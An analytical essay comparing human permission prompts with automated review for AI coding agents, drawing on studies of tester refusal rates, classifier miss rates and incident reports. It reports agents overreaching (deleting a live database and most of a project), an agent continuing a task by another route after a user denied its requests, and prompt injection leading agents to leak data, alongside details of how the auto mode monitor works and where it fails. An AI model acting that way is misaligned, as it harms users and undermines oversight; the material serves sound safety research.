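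Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous commands. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the command never ran.

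Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers' review would have added very little to auto mode.

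Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the approvals, because testers who refused 17% throughout would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874.

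### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of programmers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People might refuse more often when a command threatens their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike `make clean && make`.

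Anthropic published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the new default for most Claude Code plans, so it had a commercial reason to make manual review look bad. The post doesn't list the commands or explain how Anthropic chose the testers. Its text calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

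The comparison also measures only how often dangerous commands were caught, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester met one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

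People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 had to approve or deny all 18 of its actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

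These figures give a rough sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.7 for Yan's group. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts overall. If Anthropic's testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would make them worse than Yan's group at recognizing bad requests and more reluctant to refuse them.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. That may have helped, but the session was short and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They judged some actions much more strictly than others. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. As in Anthropic's experiment, nothing real was at stake.

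The 34 participants spent an average of 142 seconds deciding on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt. Even a prompt that people usually approve can be worth that time if the possible loss is large enough. In the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 2,000 working hours, a prompt that stops 13.6% of such actions saves about 98 seconds on average. If the possible loss is only ten hours, it saves about half a second.

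### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. It takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate doesn't show whether users are careful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 100, plus 2,900 harmless requests that they didn't want for other reasons. A careless user who refused 3,000 requests at random would stop about three of the dangerous ones. Both would have an approval rate of 97%. A user who refused only the dangerous requests would have a higher rate, 99.9%.

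Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Anthropic believes that they examine plans more closely than single commands, of which they reject 3%. This is plausible, because plans are easier to understand and users see far fewer of them. But the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, and plans probably deserve rejection more often than a request to run some tests.

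Many users skip some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Nearly half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written their own rules to allow certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything without approval.

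Some of these choices may be sensible. Anthropic's documentation recommends skipping prompts only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage, but its figures don't show how many users follow that advice. For users who skip prompts outside such an environment, the 13.6% catch rate overstates the protection because their sessions have no prompts to stop a dangerous action.

Anthropic also compared harm between manual approval and auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded each session for how much damage the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. The agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

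Unlike in the experiment, people were working on their own projects. However, users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports covered 13 products and included 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand and used an AI agent to label the full set, then reviewed its work.

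User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear. These add up to 111, so six reports must fall into both groups. In these reports, missing prompts were a more common factor than unclear ones.

One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection because it blocked the agent from removing duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

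Reports like these can't show how often prompts work, because a programmer who refuses a bad command has little reason to post about it, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. They also don't show that a prompt would have helped in the 80 cases. If users had refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80.

### How programmers say they decide

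Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. People could choose several answers:

| What they said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Mainly check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

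Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' volunteers said they read permission requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups may differ, but people also tend to overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues recruited through contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

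Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the request. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control of the machine. Checking some requests more closely than others is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it depends on the prompt showing what kind of action the agent will take. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes files, even though the word "delete" doesn't appear in the command.

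Even after a user refuses a request, an agent may continue the task another way. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex then stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set. Claude Code lets users give a reason when they refuse, which the agent takes into account as it continues. This helps if the user objected to one method, but a user who objected to the outcome has to say so.

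Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as deleting data or reading passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without looking closely. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code. Code review can't replace a check on actions, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

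Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Some other difference in how these people work may explain it, but the result doesn't support the idea that hearing about such problems makes people check more.

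### Fatigue, time pressure and uninformative prompts

People often call every careless click "approval fatigue", but careless clicks can have at least three different causes. Fatigue in the narrower sense grows with the number of prompts. One of Salerno's interviewees was concerned about permissions at first, but saw so many similar requests that "I stopped caring". The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this, as does the habituation researchers found with browser warnings. Some of the decline may also be reasonable learning, since 50 harmless requests in a row are evidence that the next one will be harmless.

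*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make people less safe if fatigue is strong enough. In its model, each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so minor requests leave less for serious ones. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, so it can't show how many prompts are too many.

Time pressure can make someone careless even at the first prompt. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. At the eight seconds per prompt in Yan's experiment, 200 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes, plus the time needed to resume the interrupted work. No experiment here varied the deadline, so the evidence that time pressure causes carelessness is self-reported.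 These reports also make it hard to separate time pressure from fatigue. In Salerno's survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped an agent's account of its reasoning because of "time, fatigue, or information overload", which the survey combined in a single answer.

Even a rested person with plenty of time could not judge a command from an uninformative prompt. The two `make clean` projects show this most clearly, and the 31 incident reports show that it happens in practice. Uninformative prompts are a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's result, because the planted commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. But a tester who sees one line of code may not recognize a danger that is clear to the engineer who designed the test.

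Wu and Wermke's survey hints that a more informative check might help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show each changed line before and after, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to passwords. These developers may be more careful in general, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because developers who said they reviewed most of the agent's code carefully were no more careful about its actions.

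## Can fewer or better checks give the same protection?

Approval prompts for coding agents often appear too frequently and show too little information. Four designs reduce the number of prompts: confining the agent to a sandbox, having the user approve a plan once, applying rules the user wrote in advance, and having software review each action. A fifth keeps the prompts but describes what an action will do instead of showing the command.

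| Design | What it protects against | When it interrupts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Harm to files and servers outside a set boundary | When the agent needs something beyond the boundary | Harm happens inside the boundary or through a permitted route |
| Plan approval | A wrong overall approach | Once, before the work starts | The agent departs from the plan or meets something unforeseen |
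| User-written rules | Types of action the user has forbidden | Whenever the rule is "ask" | Rules are too broad or put off the decision |
| Automated review | Actions the reviewer judges risky | When the reviewer asks, or after repeated blocks | The reviewer misjudges what the user wanted |
| Consequence prompts | Actions that look harmless without their history | Before each important action | The summary is wrong, or the user approves anyway |

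Most agent products combine several safeguards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian) surveyed 21 products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 applied policies that users wrote.

### Confining the agent

A sandbox uses the computer's operating system to limit which files a program can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files in the project folder without asking, but not files elsewhere. Its internet traffic goes through a separate program that allows only approved servers. If Claude Code needs any other access, the user gets a prompt.

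These limits also cover any script that a command starts, so they apply even when the command's text doesn't show what the command will do. For example, the malicious package that reads a user's login key could not send it to an attacker's server unless the user had approved that server.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. With that reduction, a programmer who would otherwise see 200 prompts a day would see 32. If each prompt took eight seconds, the daily time spent on them would fall from 27 minutes to about four. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm prevented.

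A sandbox does little to protect what is inside it. The `make clean` command that deletes a project's source code would still run, because the agent needs to be able to change the project's folder. A sandbox can also give an agent too much access. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to a sandbox that let the agent change live systems during development work.

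Attackers can also use the routes a sandbox leaves open. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted network routes and at boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment.

This is a serious limitation for the office manager, whose assistant has to send email to be useful. A sandbox that allows access to the mail server allows email to strangers as well as to the supplier. Claude Code's web version handles a similar problem by passing code submissions through a separate program that checks their destination. An email product could likewise restrict recipients to people already in the thread. That would stop the assistant from sending bank statements to a new address, but not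 from sending the supplier the wrong contract.

Boundaries also tend to widen over time, as users click "always allow" and rarely revisit that choice. Wang, Li and Tian found only two products that helped users narrow them. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no setting in the app to revoke that session's access.

### Approving a plan once

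In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and switch to automated review, approve it and check each edit by hand, or ask for changes. The user can therefore approve the agent's plan and choose how closely its work will be supervised with a single click.

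Users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people missed some errors planted in plans, even when the interface displayed questions about the steps.

Approving a plan in advance also can't account for what the agent encounters later. Suppose the manager approves a plan to reply with the delivery date and attach the contract, but the agent then reads a hidden instruction in the thread to attach bank statements. The approved plan prevents this only if software checks each later action against it. Otherwise, a sandbox or a reviewer has to stop the extra attachment.

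Plan mode's own protection also has a gap. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission prompts, Claude Code tells the agent not to edit during planning but doesn't block edits. The user then relies on the model to follow an instruction, as Summer Yue did.

### Rules written in advance

The experiment in which Yan asked people to approve each of an agent's 18 actions also tested two alternatives. One group set four rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions and passed some to the participant.

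| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when people approved each one, 96.9% with automated review, and also a high share with rules. But people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between rules and automated review was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable time saving.

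The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules people wrote were "ask", which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When prompted, the rules group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted about every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. However, the groups didn't see the same prompts, because the rules group saw only the actions they had asked to decide on.

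The automated reviewer referred ten of the 18 actions to participants, including all seven that overreached, and participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking all ten would have stopped every overreaching action, but also three necessary ones. It would also have overruled many participants, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including calling the airport, which most participants were happy for the agent to do.

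Rules also depend on software correctly identifying the actions they cover. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules based on these categories failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

Software could instead infer a person's rules from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether they would share particular data with an assistant in imagined situations, such as giving a tax tool their social security number. The researchers then gave a language model each person's earlier choices and privacy attitudes, along with predictions based on people who had chosen similarly.

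The model correctly predicted 85.1% of the remaining choices, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Using only its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but those covered 25.9% of requests, so people would still have to decide on about three in four.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that always says yes, which would have been right 69.3% of the time because people granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. The model was right only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's choices, although adding choices from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8 points. Wu and colleagues also tested the model only on "always share" and "never share" answers, leaving out one-time answers, which may have been harder to predict.

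Software that copies people's choices can also fail to protect them, because it will share too much data if they do. When participants mistakenly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode hands most permission decisions to a classifier. Anthropic describes this sequence for each action:

1. Claude Code checks the user's saved rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets it run. Auto mode ignores broad rules that would let the agent run any program.
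2. Actions that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, normally go ahead. Changes to certain protected files still need review.
3. The classifier reviews everything else. It starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons through it.
4. If the classifier still objects, the action doesn't run. The agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the user can retry the blocked action with manual approval.
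5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Once the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. If nobody is available to answer a prompt, as in an automated overnight run, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages. Anthropic left these out so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous action and an attacker's hidden text can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scanner checks incoming content for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them. But the classifier can lack context as a result. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the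 classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The classifier also treats a limit that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", as a reason to block. But it has to find the limit in the conversation each time, so, unlike a saved "deny" rule, the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session.

False blocks alone should rarely cause a pause. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured, it would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. When auto mode does pause, the decision goes back to a person, who has more reason to be suspicious than with an ordinary prompt. But someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will both approve the action and restart auto mode.

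In a May 2026 survey, Wang, Li and Tian wrote that no product had adopted screening that asks for approval only when an action seems risky. Claude Code already had a feature close to this, called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on March 24 as a research preview for one type of plan, which the survey may not have counted as full adoption. Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users in July and the default on most plans in August. It differs from the screening the survey described because it normally blocks a risky action first and asks the user only after repeated blocks.

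The three researchers took the absence of fully automated checks as evidence that companies found human decisions more reliable. Auto mode weakens that evidence, although it still relies on users' rules and falls back on asking for their approval.

### What auto mode catches and what it costs

The classifier's two stages make different mistakes. The table gives Anthropic's results from when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now normally runs on Sonnet 5.

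| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For a programmer whose agent takes 200 ordinary actions a day, the second stage cuts false blocks from 17 a day to about one, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many overreaching actions. If overreaching actions count as the wrong outputs, the classifier's sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and its criterion from about −0.1 to 0.8. It therefore distinguishes overreaching actions from ordinary ones better, but is also more likely to let actions of both kinds through. The 17% miss rate with the second stage is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

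In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a code submission without meaning to let it overwrite the shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, a different workload from Anthropic's.

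Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and reports that the changes cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. In prompt injection tests that Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so most of that protection came from the models. The evidence for automated review is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's reviewer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

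Among flagged real sessions graded by an AI model, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested. The sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen their own mode.

That element of choice also affects Anthropic's productivity figure. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more batches of code for merging into a project. Fewer interruptions could explain that, but people who already hand more work to agents may also be more likely to adopt auto mode. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

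### Showing what an action will do

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still miss the danger if it depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and the user sees the right recipient and an ordinary-looking file name.

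The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to show the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't state whether the action broke the user's instructions. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

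| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones between the first prompt and the last (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). They also refused more readily (the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2).

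Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence view and seven of 30 with the full log.

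The consequence view took 17 seconds longer than the short description. In the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 2,000 working hours, stopping the extra dangerous actions would save almost four minutes per prompt. If the possible loss were ten hours, it would save about one second. Both estimates leave out the extra legitimate requests that people refused. They also depend on people being as alert when unsafe requests are rare as they were in a study where half the requests were unsafe.

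A real product would need software to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, the share of attacks in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

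The monitor depends on complete records. When some were missing, it detected only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate work completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and asking a person about cases where evidence is missing. They didn't test what people do when the stated consequence is wrong, and a confident but mistaken summary could lead someone to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned.

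### What a person can still add

Some decisions depend on facts that no reviewer can find in the conversation. The office manager may know that a competitor is about to buy the supplier, or that the contract has a confidential price list attached. Wang, Li and Tian argue that even a perfect model can't resolve an ambiguity when only the user has the missing information. They cite a study in which letting coding agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%. That is better evidence for asking people for information, preferably before the work starts, than for asking them to approve commands.

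Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. If an employee approves a payment, the company knows who made the decision and can ask why. But a record of the approval is of little use if the prompt didn't show the employee what would happen, and it can be misleading if the product sometimes acts without approval. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it created an email draft without asking them. A manager relying on that setting could wrongly tell a client that a person had approved every action.

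The case for human approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. If an agent moves an email to the wrong folder, the user can move it back, so an undo button may be more useful than a prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Mistakenly emailing a client or deleting a backup does far more harm than the delay of checking first. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In auto mode, users can do this by writing "ask" rules, which always bring up a prompt before the actions they cover.

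The quality of that prompt affects how many dangerous actions get through. Suppose automated review misses 17% of dangerous actions, and a person also checks every irreversible action. If people approve 55% of unsafe requests, as they did with the short description, about 9% of dangerous irreversible actions get past both checks. With the consequence view, about 4% do. These estimates assume that people are as likely to catch the dangerous actions that software misses as any others. That was not true of Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only about 5% of those that auto mode had missed.
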